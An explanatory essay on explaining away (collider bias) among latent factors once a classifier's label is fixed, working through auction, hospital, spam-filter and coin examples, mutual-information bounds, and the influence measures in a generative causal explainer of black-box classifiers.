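# Explaining away between latent factors given a classifier's label, and whether learned representations should show it

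## What does it mean for independent factors to become dependent once the label is fixed?

Explaining away can happen when two independent events can each cause a third. Once someone knows that the third has happened, learning about one of the causes changes the probability of the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, and epidemiologists often call it collider bias.

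The pattern matters in machine learning because a classifier's decision also has several causes. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, and the assigned class is the label, written Y. Many classifiers choose the label by first computing a probability for every class. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but a much smaller number of unobserved variables, called latent factors, determine most of them. These include which object is in view, what colour it is and where the light comes from.

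A representation is a short list of numbers that a model computes to stand for an input. Each number is a learned factor, which may or may not match a true factor such as colour. A generative model does the reverse, producing an input from a list of factor values. An engineer can use it to change one factor, leave the rest alone, and check whether the classifier's label changes.

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, built explanations this way. In their simplest illustration, which uses coloured shapes and a classifier that detects colour, the output changes with the learned factor for colour but not with the one for shape. They designed the method to learn independent factors. Using an auction as an example, they also pointed out that this independence generally breaks down once the label is known, and they doubted that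 learned factors would show the same pattern as meaningful ones.

### The auction

Suppose a classifier sorts paintings into "sold" and "not sold", and two factors matter, beauty and historical value. The original example has no numbers, so assume for convenience that three in ten paintings are beautiful, three in ten have historical value, and a painting sells if it has at least one of the two.

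Suppose also that the qualities are independent, which means that knowing about one is no help in guessing the other. Of the paintings with historical value, 30% are beautiful, and so are 30% of the paintings without it. The chance that a painting has both is then the product of the separate chances, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A hundred typical paintings divide up like this:

| | Historical value | No historical value |
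|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 9 (sold) | 21 (sold) |
| Not beautiful | 21 (sold) | 49 (not sold) |

Fifty-one paintings sell, and 30 of those are beautiful, so P(beautiful | sold), the probability that a painting is beautiful given that it sold, is 30/51, or about 0.59. If a buyer learns that one of the sold paintings has no historical value, only 21 sold paintings fit, all of them beautiful, and the probability rises to 1. If the buyer learns instead that the painting does have historical value, 30 sold paintings fit, 9 of them beautiful, and the probability falls to 0.3, the same as before the buyer knew it had sold. Historical value is enough to sell a painting by itself, so the sale is no longer evidence of beauty.

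The dependence comes from leaving out the 49 paintings that did not sell, not from any change in the paintings themselves. In the full hundred, those 49 are the reason that a lack of historical value is no sign of beauty. Without them, any painting that lacks one quality must have the other.

In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) describe conditioning on a variable as filtering the data into groups by that variable's value. Two factors are conditionally independent given the label if they are independent inside every such group. Beauty and historical value are independent in the whole collection but dependent among the sold paintings, so they are not conditionally independent given the label. We call this kind of dependence explaining-away dependence.

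### Hospital patients and a burglar alarm

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, cautioned medical statisticians that the same kind of two-by-two table can call for different interpretations depending on how the data were collected. A laboratory scientist divides animals into two groups, treats one, and then counts the results. A statistician working from hospital records sorts the patients after all the effects have occurred.

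His example involved gallbladder inflammation and diabetes, either of which can put a person in hospital. A patient without diabetes must have come in for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder, so gallbladder inflammation is more common among these patients than among the general public. The hospital's records can therefore show a relationship between the two illnesses that does not exist outside the hospital.

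*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a recent example of the problem: a hypothetical review of whether gallbladder inflammation makes type II diabetes worse among hospital patients. The sample would include many people with severe diabetes and a healthy gallbladder, many with mild diabetes and an inflamed one, and very few with both severe diabetes and inflammation. Inflammation would therefore appear to go with milder diabetes. People with mild diabetes and a healthy gallbladder would be missing, like the 49 unsold paintings, because they are not in hospital. The guide recommends framing the question without reference to the hospital so that the review includes these people.

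Computer scientists came to the effect through work on expert systems. In the early 1980s Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, was looking for ways to make these systems reason with uncertain evidence. Kim and Pearl (1983), in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, tell the story of a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he drives home, the radio reports an earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and both could happen on the same day. The report still makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm. Without the neighbour's call, news of an earthquake would not have changed the probability of a burglary.

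*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) made this part of a general theory of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between nodes. In a causal network, the arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Pearl thought explaining away was very common in ordinary reasoning. For example, a doctor who finds evidence for one disease becomes less inclined to suspect others, even though the patient could well have two.

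Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, use the example of a wet pavement, which could be caused by rain or by a sprinkler. Seeing the wet pavement makes both more likely, and then seeing the sprinkler on makes rain less likely again. They note that this last step is especially hard to reproduce in older, rule-based systems. If a system combines the rule "if the sprinkler is on, the pavement is wet" with the rule "if the pavement is wet, it has probably rained", it will treat a running sprinkler as evidence of rain.

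The effect can be far stronger than in the auction. *Explaining away*, a lecture slide from the University of Toronto, describes a small network in which a house can jump because a truck hits it or because of an earthquake. With the weights on the slide, each cause has a prior probability of about 1 in 22,000, and either one alone makes the house jump half the time. Once the house has jumped, the chance that a truck hit it is about one half. Learning that an earthquake occurred lowers that chance to about 1 in 11,000.

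Pearl was right to treat this effect as good reasoning, and Berkson was also right to treat it as a trap. After hearing about an earthquake, Mr. Holmes is correct to worry less about this particular alarm. He would make the mistake Berkson warned about if he saw that burglaries and earthquakes rarely appeared together in a file of past alarms and concluded that earthquakes prevent burglaries.

### Common effects, common causes and chains

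Pearl distinguished three ways two variables can connect through a third, based on the direction of the arrows. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give simple examples of two of them.

In a chain, one variable influences another through a middle variable. People who work longer hours have less time to train for a race, and people who train less run more slowly, so working hours and race times are related. But among runners who train for the same number of hours, working hours don't help predict race times.

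With a common cause, the middle variable influences the other two. Hot days bring more ice cream sales and more violent crime, so sales and crime rise together. The relationship disappears among days with the same temperature.

A common effect, also called a collider, behaves in the opposite way. Pearl and Russell's example has two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin comes up heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads.

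In a chain or under a common cause, the two outer variables are related only through the middle one, so fixing it removes the connection. A common effect creates no connection between its causes, but fixing it adds a condition that they must meet together (at least one head, at least one good quality in the painting), so the value of one limits what the other can be.

Pearl added that the causes may become dependent even if we don't observe their common effect, as long as we observe a consequence of that effect. This matters for classifiers. In Pearl's example, Mr. Holmes never hears his alarm, but a phone call about it is enough to make the alarm's possible causes dependent.

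### Learning a factor's value and changing it

Explaining away concerns what someone should believe after learning a fact, not what would happen if the fact were changed. Once we know a painting has sold, learning about its historical value should change how beautiful we expect it to be, even though historical value doesn't affect beauty.

Pearl and Russell use a sprinkler to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. In their example, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither from the fact that it is running.

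The same difference appears in the auction example. Of the 51 sold paintings, 21 have no historical value, and all 21 are beautiful. If a generative model instead sets historical value to zero in all 51 and leaves beauty alone, 30 of them are beautiful, the same 30 as before. Beauty doesn't change because the factors are independent and neither influences the other. If the classifier runs again on the altered paintings, the 21 that had sold on historical value alone switch to "not sold".

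So if we discover that a sold painting has no historical value, we can make a confident guess about its beauty, but if someone edited that value out, we have no basis for a new guess.

### Why the classifier's label comes last

The auction reasoning applies to a real classifier only if the label is an effect of the factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues made sure of this in their causal diagram. They required that the explanation concern the classifier's output rather than the true classes, and that the diagram include a link from input to output, since that is how a classifier operates. In their diagram, arrows run from the independent factors to the input, and from the input to the output, Y.

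The arrows from the factors actually meet at the input, with the label one step further down. This is the position of the neighbour's phone call, and Pearl's point about downstream variables applies: fixing the label can make the factors dependent. The argument needs no knowledge of what goes on inside the classifier. A classifier computes its output from the input, so every factor that shapes the input lies upstream of the label, including factors that make no difference to it. (Shape makes no difference to the colour detector, and separating such factors from the influential ones is the main job of the method that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proposed.)

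The true class of an input can have a different causal role from the classifier's label. Measles causes fever and a rash. If Y is the patient's actual disease, Y is a common cause, and fever and rash may well be related in the population but independent among patients with the same disease. Kim and Pearl assumed that several symptoms of one cause usually behave like this. If Y is a program's diagnosis based on the fever and rash, Y is an effect of both, and explaining away becomes possible. People use the word "measles" for both the disease and the program's output, so it is easy to confuse two diagrams whose arrows point in opposite directions.

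### Dependence in bits

Researchers often use mutual information, written I(A;B), to measure how dependent two factors A and B are. It is the average amount of uncertainty about B that knowing A removes, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero when A and B are independent and positive otherwise. I(A;B|Y) is the same quantity when Y is already known.

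In the example of the two coins and the bell, seeing one coin removes no uncertainty about the other before we know whether the bell rang, so their mutual information is zero. If the bell rings, three equally likely outcomes remain: both coins are heads, only the first is, or only the second is. Each coin now has a two-thirds chance of being heads, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. Suppose we then look at the second coin. One time in three it is tails, so the first must be heads and no uncertainty remains. Two times in three it is heads, so the first is equally likely to be heads or tails, which is one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is about 0.67 bits, so looking at the second coin removes about 0.25 bits on average.

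When the bell doesn't ring, both coins must be tails, so the mutual information between them is zero. The bell rings three-quarters of the time, and the mutual information is then about 0.25 bits, so I(A;B|Y) is three-quarters of that, or about 0.19 bits.

This dependence raises two questions for classifiers. The first is how an explanation should divide credit for a label among several factors. If the factors are dependent given the label, naming one changes what a reader should expect of the others, and the right division is not obvious. The second is whether learned factors should also show explaining-away dependence, and whether the model has got something wrong if they don't. Beauty and historical value show it because they are real qualities that both affect the sale. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encouraged their learned factors to be independent, but had no general reason to expect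 them to correspond to anything meaningful.

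## When does the dependence arise, and how large can it be?

In the auction, learning that a sold painting had one good quality made the other less likely. With a different classifier, learning this could make the other quality more likely or leave its probability unchanged, depending on how the two factors combine to produce the label.

### The sign rule

Suppose two factors are each present or absent, such as a link and a demand for urgent action in an email. A spam filter flags some emails (Y=1) and lets the others through (Y=0). Let p11 be the chance that it flags an email with both features, p10 the chance for an email with only the link, p01 for one with only the urgent demand, and p00 for one with neither. These chances can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the filter's decision also depends on other things in the email.

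If the two features are independent, Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged emails that have any particular combination a, b:

P(a, b | Y=1) = P(a) × P(b) × p(a,b) / P(Y=1)

An odds ratio captures the direction of the dependence. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here we take the odds of an urgent demand among flagged emails with a link, and divide them by the odds among flagged emails without one. An answer of 1 means no dependence. Below 1, a link makes an urgent demand less likely, and above 1 it makes one more likely. When we put the formula above into this ratio, P(a), P(b) and P(Y=1) all cancel, leaving

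odds ratio given Y=1 = (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

For the emails that the filter lets through, the formula is the same with every p replaced by 1 − p. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) prove this result in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* and show that the covariance and the risk difference always have the same direction of association as the odds ratio. How common the two features are can change the size of the covariance and the risk difference, but not their sign.

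Here are three invented filters:

| | p00 | p10 | p01 | p11 | Odds ratio, flagged | Odds ratio, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is nearly enough | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 2.25 |
| Each feature needs the other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| The effects multiply | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With the first filter, a link explains away an urgent demand, as in the auction. With the second, neither feature alone raises the chance of a flag much, so if a flagged email has a link, it probably has an urgent demand too. With the third, a link doubles the chance of a flag, an urgent demand triples it, and the two together multiply it by six, so the features are independent among flagged emails but dependent among the rest.

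Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, gave the name "product synergy" to the property that determines the direction of the dependence. They pointed out that confirming one cause can also raise belief in another, the opposite of explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give the full definition and note that each value of the common effect has its own product synergy. A classifier with ten classes therefore has ten signs for every pair of factors, which can differ from one another.

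According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), explaining away occurs when one cause multiplies the chance of the effect by less if the other cause is present. For example, at a university that admits students for either ability or parental donations, ability multiplies an applicant's chance of admission by less if their parents have donated.

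Berkson's hospital figures show that selection can create either a positive or a negative dependence. Nguyen and colleagues took two of his scenarios. Both start from the same population of ten million people, in whom diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are independent. In the first, diabetes multiplies the chance of entering the hospital sample by about 1.4 and inflammation multiplies it by about 1.1. Having both multiplies it by 2.3, more than the 1.5 expected if the separate effects multiplied. The odds ratio in the hospital is 1.504, so the two illnesses seem to go together. In the second, the separate factors are 11 and 6, and having both raises the chance by a factor of about 20, far less than their product of 66. The odds ratio is 0.312, so each illness seems to protect against the other.

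Two features can strengthen each other's effect on the label and still explain each other away, which makes explaining away easy to miss. Suppose a filter never flags an email with neither a link nor an urgent demand, flags one in ten emails with just one of them, and flags every email with both. Together, the features raise the flag rate by far more than the sum of their separate effects. But p00, the probability of flagging an email with neither feature, is zero. The odds ratio among flagged emails is therefore also zero, because a flagged email without a link must have an urgent demand.

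VanderWeele and Robins (2007), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning*, showed that some knowledge of the mechanism can settle such cases. They list the separate ways an effect can come about, which for the filter are a link alone, an urgent demand alone, the two together, or something else. Their follow-up, *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009), gives rules for causes that can only promote the effect. The dependence among flagged emails cannot be positive if nothing besides the link and the demand ever triggers a flag, and it cannot be negative if one of the two triggers a flag only in combination with the other. Without this kind of knowledge, either sign is possible.

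### Hidden factors and unreliable labels

A photograph has many more than two factors, and the ones we leave out can change the sign for the ones we look at. Druzdzel and Henrion give an example with two causes, A and B, and a third, X, that nobody observes. The table shows the chance of the effect:

| | Neither A nor B | One of them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X present | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| X absent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.99 |

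If X is present, the odds ratio between A and B given the effect is 0.99 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.93. If X is absent, it is zero, so A and B explain each other away in both cases. But if X is present half the time and we don't know whether it is present, the chances of the effect with neither, one or both of A and B average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.99. The odds ratio is then 0.99 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.19, so A makes B more likely.

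The sign of the dependence between two factors can therefore change with the distribution of everything else that influences the label. For example, the same classifier could show one sign when tested only on brightly lit photographs and the opposite sign when tested on a mix of bright and dark ones.

A common model called the "noisy-OR" avoids this problem. In it, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one succeeds. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that causes in a noisy-OR never become positively dependent when the effect occurs, whatever other causes are at work. Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions*, showed that they stay exactly independent when the effect is absent. In his example, paw prints in a house could come from a Persian cat or a tabby. If we find prints, evidence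 of a Persian makes a tabby less likely. If we find none, both cats become less likely, but learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other.

That independence holds only when the effect is certain to be absent. In the example of two coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads, suppose we can't hear the bell and rely on a friend, who is usually right and reports that it stayed silent. If the first coin is heads, the bell must have rung and the friend was wrong, so the report is no longer evidence about the second coin. If the first coin is tails, the report still suggests that the second is tails. Heads on one coin therefore makes heads on the other more likely. Druzdzel and Henrion found this reversal of explaining away for every noisy-OR when the evidence against the effect is inconclusive.

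### With two classes, some dependence is unavoidable

In the third spam filter, the features were independent among flagged emails but not among the others. When two independent factors both affect a two-class classifier's label, they must be dependent within at least one class.

The proof works for factors with any number of values. Let w1 and w0 be the shares of inputs with labels 1 and 0. Let f1 and f0 be the probabilities of a given value of the first factor within classes 1 and 0, and let g1 and g0 be the corresponding probabilities for a given value of the second factor.

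Suppose the factors are independent inside each class. The chance of finding both values together, over all inputs, is then

w1 f1 g1 + w0 f0 g0

If the factors are also independent overall, this must equal the product of their separate chances:

(w1 f1 + w0 f0) × (w1 g1 + w0 g0)

Subtracting the second expression from the first, and using the fact that w1 + w0 = 1, leaves

w1 w0 (f1 − f0)(g1 − g0)

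This must be zero for every pair of values. If f1 and f0 differ for even one value of the first factor, then g1 and g0 must be equal for every value of the second. At least one factor therefore has the same distribution in both classes, so it is independent of the label.

Suppose the first factor is the one with the same distribution in both classes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label 1 given both factors is w1 f1 g1 divided by the joint probability of their values. Since f1 now equals the first factor's overall probability, it cancels, so the first factor makes no difference to the label, even in combination with the second. Agosta reached the same conclusion for binary factors.

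A related formula gives the direction and size of the dependence. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Two independent factors have zero covariance overall. That zero is the sum of two parts: the average covariance inside the classes, and the covariance that comes from differences between the classes. The parts must cancel, so

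average covariance within classes = − w1 w0 d1 d2

where d1 is how much higher the first factor's average is in class 1 than in class 0, and d2 is the same for the second factor. For the coins and the bell, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average is 2/3 when the bell rings and 0 when it doesn't. The formula gives −(3/4)(1/4)(2/3)(2/3), or −1/12.

If both factors push the label in the same direction, d1 and d2 have the same sign and the average covariance is negative, so at least one class must show negative dependence. If they push in opposite directions, at least one class must show positive dependence. Nguyen and colleagues prove both statements for two-valued factors. They add that if the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor, one class shows positive dependence and the other negative.

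Researchers in algorithmic fairness know the two-class result in another form. Suppose a lender scores applicants, each of whom will either repay or default. One fairness criterion, called independence or statistical parity, requires the score to be independent of the applicant's group. Another, called separation or equalized odds, requires the score to be independent of group among the applicants who repay, and also among those who default. Group and score correspond to the two factors, and the true outcome corresponds to the label. The same algebra applies even though the outcome is not a classifier's output, because the argument uses only probabilities. Both criteria can therefore hold only if every group repays at the same rate or the score is useless for predicting repayment. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*,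 derive an exact relationship between these two criteria and a third, predictive parity, for the usual case in which a model satisfies them only approximately.

### With more classes, it can disappear

The proof fails once there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier sees a red or blue object in bright or dim light and labels it "bright red", "bright blue", "dim red" or "dim blue". Colour and lighting both affect the label, but neither varies within a class, so they are independent given the label.

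Three classes are enough for a classifier to use both colour and lighting while leaving them independent within every class. For example, it could label every dim photograph "too dark" and every other photograph "red" or "blue". The "too dark" class then contains both colours and the other two contain one each, but lighting doesn't vary within any class, so it is independent of colour.

The factors don't have to stop varying for this to happen. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2014), in *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs*, reproduce a table of 28 cases that Birch published in 1963. Two factors, X and Z, are independent overall, with seven cases for each of the four combinations. They are also independent inside each of three classes, although both are related to the class:

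| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Cases with X | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cases with Z | 6 | 6 | 2 |

X helps to tell class 0 from class 1, and Z helps to tell class 2 from the other two. X and Z are independent given the label only if the numbers are fairly exact, so a real classifier would rarely meet this condition by chance. But the example shows that factors relevant to a label need not be dependent once we know the label.

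Some training methods require factors to be independent within each class. Whether the true factors can meet this requirement therefore depends on the classifier. No model can meet it using the true factors if they are independent and both influence a two-class label, but they meet it automatically if the label has four classes and determines the value of both factors.

### How many bits the dependence can reach

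For more than two factors, researchers often use total correlation, which measures all the dependence among a group of variables at once. It is the sum of their separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. Write z for the whole list of factors, zi for one of them, and H for uncertainty in bits. Given the label,

TC(z|Y) = Σ H(zi|Y) − H(z|Y)

Learning the label reduces the uncertainty about each factor by I(zi;Y), and the uncertainty about the whole list by I(z;Y). We can therefore rewrite the formula as

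TC(z|Y) = Σ [H(zi) − I(zi;Y)] − [H(z) − I(z;Y)]

If the factors are independent overall, their separate uncertainties add up to the joint uncertainty, so those terms cancel:

TC(z|Y) = I(z;Y) − Σ I(zi;Y)

The dependence given the label equals the information the factors carry about the label together, minus the sum of what each carries alone. In the auction, the two qualities together carry 1.00 bits and each alone carries 0.38 bits, so the dependence is 0.23 bits (calculated from unrounded values).

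Four simple classifiers show how much the dependence can vary. Their inputs are two independent factors, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. COPY outputs both values, so it has four classes. OR outputs 1 if at least one factor is 1, AND outputs 1 only if both are, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is.

| | I(z;Y) | I(z1;Y) | I(z2;Y) | I(z1;z2\|Y) | Where the dependence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
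| COPY | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nowhere |
| OR | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 | Only in Y=1 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 | Only in Y=0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | In both classes |

The bell is an example of OR. AND is its mirror image, and a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys is a strict AND. If the safe stayed shut and one key turned, the other did not. If it opened, both keys turned, so neither factor varies among opened safes. The odds ratio there is zero divided by zero, and the sign rule does not apply.

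If a car detector labels a photograph "car" only when it detects both wheels and windows, a search among the photographs labelled "car" will find no dependence between the two. The dependence appears only among the photographs labelled "not car".

XOR is like a staircase light with a switch at each end. We can't infer either switch's position from the light alone, but if we also see one switch, we know the position of the other. Since neither switch alone carries information about the light, nothing is subtracted, and the dependence between the switches reaches a full bit.

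A full bit is also the most that any two-class label can produce. Since the terms I(zi;Y) are never negative, TC(z|Y) can't exceed I(z;Y), and the factors can't carry more information about the label than the label contains:

TC(z|Y) ≤ I(z;Y) ≤ H(Y)

H(Y) is at most one bit with two classes and about 3.3 bits with ten. It limits the total dependence among all the factors, however many there are. If a two-class classifier has 100 independent factors, then however we divide them into 50 separate pairs, the dependence within those pairs adds up to at most one bit. The average over all possible pairs is therefore at most 0.02 bits.

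Measuring dependence only between pairs of factors can miss it completely. Take three fair bits and a label that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given the label, any two of the bits are still independent, but together they determine the third, so the total correlation is one bit. This is consistent with the two-class result, which concerns a pair's combined effect on the label, because no pair has any effect here when the third bit is unknown.

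The ceiling applies to the average over classes, and the dependence within a rare class can be much larger. Within a class that contains 1% of inputs, a combination of factor values can be at most 100 times as common as it is overall, which limits the dependence there to log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. In the example of the house that jumps because of a truck or an earthquake, the two causes share nearly one bit of information among the jumps. But the house jumps only about once in 22,000 times, so the average over both outcomes is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that explaining away was negligible among the jumps.

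I(z1;z2|Y) can also be low because two large quantities nearly cancel. In *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems*, Varley (2024) divides what two factors reveal about an output into parts, including redundant information, which is available from either factor alone, and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. For independent factors, I(z1;z2|Y) is the synergy minus the redundancy. By Varley's measure of redundancy, OR has 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of redundancy, which leaves the 0.189 bits in the table. Varley warns that researchers still disagree about how to define redundancy, so the two parts are less certain than their difference.

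### Fixing the class and fixing the exact probability

Two factors can depend on each other much more strongly given the exact probability a classifier computes than given only the class it chooses. Suppose the probability of label 1 rises with the sum of the factors, z1 + z2. The exact probability then determines the sum, so knowing one factor is enough to calculate the other. Knowing only the class narrows the sum to a range.

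Varley's example of two fair dice shows the difference. The dice are independent, but given their exact total they share about 1.896 bits of information, which is all the uncertainty left about either die once we know the total. If a classifier instead outputs only whether the total is at least seven, the dice share about 0.40 bits given that output.

The gap is wider for factors that vary continuously. Suppose two independent factors each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the classifier answers 1 when their sum is positive. Each factor averages about 0.56 in one class and −0.56 in the other. The covariance formula then gives −0.32 within each class. Each factor's variance there is about 0.68, so the correlation is about −0.47. If we fix the exact probability instead of the label, the correlation is −1. The mutual information rises from under one bit to infinity,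 because each factor is continuous and now determines the other exactly.

However, a more detailed output doesn't always produce more dependence. Suppose the spam filters in the first table compute exactly the probabilities listed there. With the first filter, a probability of 0.8 means that the email has exactly one of the two features, so a link rules out an urgent demand. With the third, all four probabilities are different, so the probability alone reveals whether the email has a link and whether it has an urgent demand. No dependence remains, as with COPY.

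## How do generative explanations of a classifier treat the dependence?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues needed a measure of how much a group of learned factors influences a classifier's label so that they could search for the factors that matter to it. They considered four measures, two of which count explaining-away dependence as part of a factor's influence. The choice of measure therefore affects whether training favours factors that show this dependence.

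### How the explainer works

The generative causal explainer works with any classifier that gives a probability for each class and a gradient, which measures how each probability responds to small changes in the input. It learns K causal factors, α, which are meant to change the label, and L noncausal factors, β, which help describe the data but don't have to affect the label.

To produce an image, the explainer draws each factor's value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network called a decoder turns these values into an image, X, and the classifier computes its class probabilities for that image. In the calculations, Y is a class drawn at random with those probabilities. If the classifier is confident, Y is nearly always the classifier's label.

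Training adjusts the decoder to make this sum as large as possible:

C(α, Y) + λ × D

C is the causal influence of α on Y, D measures how closely the generated images match the real data, and λ sets the balance between them. Without D, the decoder could raise C by generating images unlike the real data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a rejected loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have got the loan approved.

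For image classifiers, the decoder is part of a variational autoencoder, whose encoder estimates the factor values behind a real image. To explain a decision, a user encodes the image, changes one factor at a time, and sees how the picture and the label change.

The user also has to choose K, L and λ. The recommended procedure starts with noncausal factors only and adds more until the match to the data stops improving. It then converts them into causal factors one at a time, raising λ after each step to restore the match, and stops when C levels off.

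α and β have the same position in the causal diagram. Only the training objective separates them, and it does not directly penalize a β that affects the label. One reviewer of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues objected that nothing guarantees that β has no effect, except in a simple case with normally distributed data.

### When mutual information measures causal influence

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues based C on information flow, a quantity that Ay and Polani defined in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006) to separate causation from correlation. Suppose two screens show the result of the same fair coin toss. The screens share one bit of mutual information, but changing one does not affect the other, so the information flow between them is zero.

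Ay and Polani compare their approach to putting dye in a river and looking for it downstream. Instead of asking how Y varies with the values of α that happen to occur, they ask how Y varies when someone sets α. Pearl's notation for setting a variable is do(α), and the information flow from α to Y is

I(α → Y) = Σ p(α) Σ p(y | do(α)) log [p(y | do(α)) / p\*(y)]

where the sums run over the values of α and Y, and p\*(y) is the average of p(y | do(α)) over all values of α. Replacing p(y | do(α)) with p(y | α) throughout gives the ordinary mutual information, I(α;Y).

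In the explainer, setting α and observing it give the same probability for class y, because the factors are independent and nothing influences them. If we set α to 2, β keeps its usual distribution, so the probability of class y is the average of p(y | α=2, β) over that distribution. If we only observe that α is 2, we learn nothing about β, so we take the same average. The argument also works if we set β as well, and the flow from α to Y is then I(α;Y|β).

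When factors are dependent, a factor that the classifier ignores can still have high mutual information with its output. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) describes a mechanism that copies its second input and ignores its first. If the two inputs always agree, the first still shares a full bit with the output. Ay's revised measure avoids this by merging values of an input that have the same effect on the mechanism's output. The first input then has only one value, so its information flow to the output is zero.

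The conference reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues were not convinced that the explainer needed causal language. According to the summary of their discussion, they thought the set-up made most of the tools of causal inference trivial, and they asked why a measure of correlation should count as a measure of causal influence. For generated images, the two measures are exactly equal because the program draws the factors independently. This is less certain for real images, because the encoder may assign them correlated factor values.

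### Four measures of influence

The measures differ in whether they score the causal factors together or average their separate scores, and in whether they fix the other factors or let them vary.

| | Other factors free | Other factors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal factors together | I(α;Y) | I(α;Y\|β) |
| Average over causal factors | (1/K) Σ I(αi;Y) | (1/K) Σ I(αi;Y \| all other factors) |

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose I(α;Y). They also proved four equations that connect the measures. If A is the average with the other factors free, B is the average with them fixed, and α¬i stands for every causal factor except αi, then

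1. I(α;Y) = A + (1/K) Σ I(α¬i;Y|αi)
2. I(α;Y|β) = B + (1/K) Σ I(α¬i;Y|β)
3. I(α;Y|β) = I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y)
4. B = A + (1/K) Σ I(αi; all other factors | Y)

Equations 1 and 2 hold for any factors, but 3 and 4 require the factors to be independent. Equation 3 matters most here because its last term is the explaining-away dependence between α and β.

To prove equation 3, we can expand the information α provides about β and Y together in two ways. Counting the information about β first gives I(α;β) + I(α;Y|β). Counting the information about Y first gives I(α;Y) + I(α;β|Y). The two totals must be equal, and I(α;β) is zero because the groups are independent.

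Fixing β can therefore raise α's score but never lower it, and the increase equals the dependence between α and β given Y. If training maximised I(α;Y|β), an extra bit of this dependence would raise the objective as much as an extra bit of information about Y from α alone.

XOR, whose label is 1 when two fair bits differ, shows why this is a problem. If α is one bit and β the other, I(α;Y) is zero, while I(α;Y|β) reaches its one-bit maximum. An explainer that maximised I(α;Y|β) could therefore reach a perfect score while listing β as noncausal, even though β affects the label exactly as much as α does.

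A better description of the same inputs lets the new α be 1 when the two original bits differ and the new β be the second original bit. The new factors are also independent and fair, and a decoder can recover both original bits from them, but now α alone determines the label. I(α;Y|β) is one bit under both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer either. I(α;Y) rises from zero to one bit, so it is higher for the description that separates the factor that determines the label from the one that has no effect on it.

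The change of description also removes the explaining-away dependence. The original bits have a full bit of it, and the new factors have none. This happens whenever the explainer succeeds completely. If we swap α and β in equation 3, we get

I(β;Y|α) = I(β;Y) + I(α;β|Y)

The left side is β's influence on the label once α is fixed. If β has no influence, the left side is zero, and both terms on the right must also be zero because neither can be negative. So if β doesn't affect the label, it can't have an explaining-away dependence with α.

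O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) when they reject simpler measures, such as the average causal effect, but the paper also rejects the measure they chose, information flow. Janzing and colleagues argue that if a causal arrow has zero strength, deleting it should leave the diagram correct. In the XOR example, the information flow from α to Y is zero, but without α's arrow the diagram can't explain how the label behaves. They instead measure an arrow's strength by how much the joint distribution changes when we cut the arrow and feed its target random values. For two independent causes, they prove that this strength equals the conditional measure, here I(α;Y|β).

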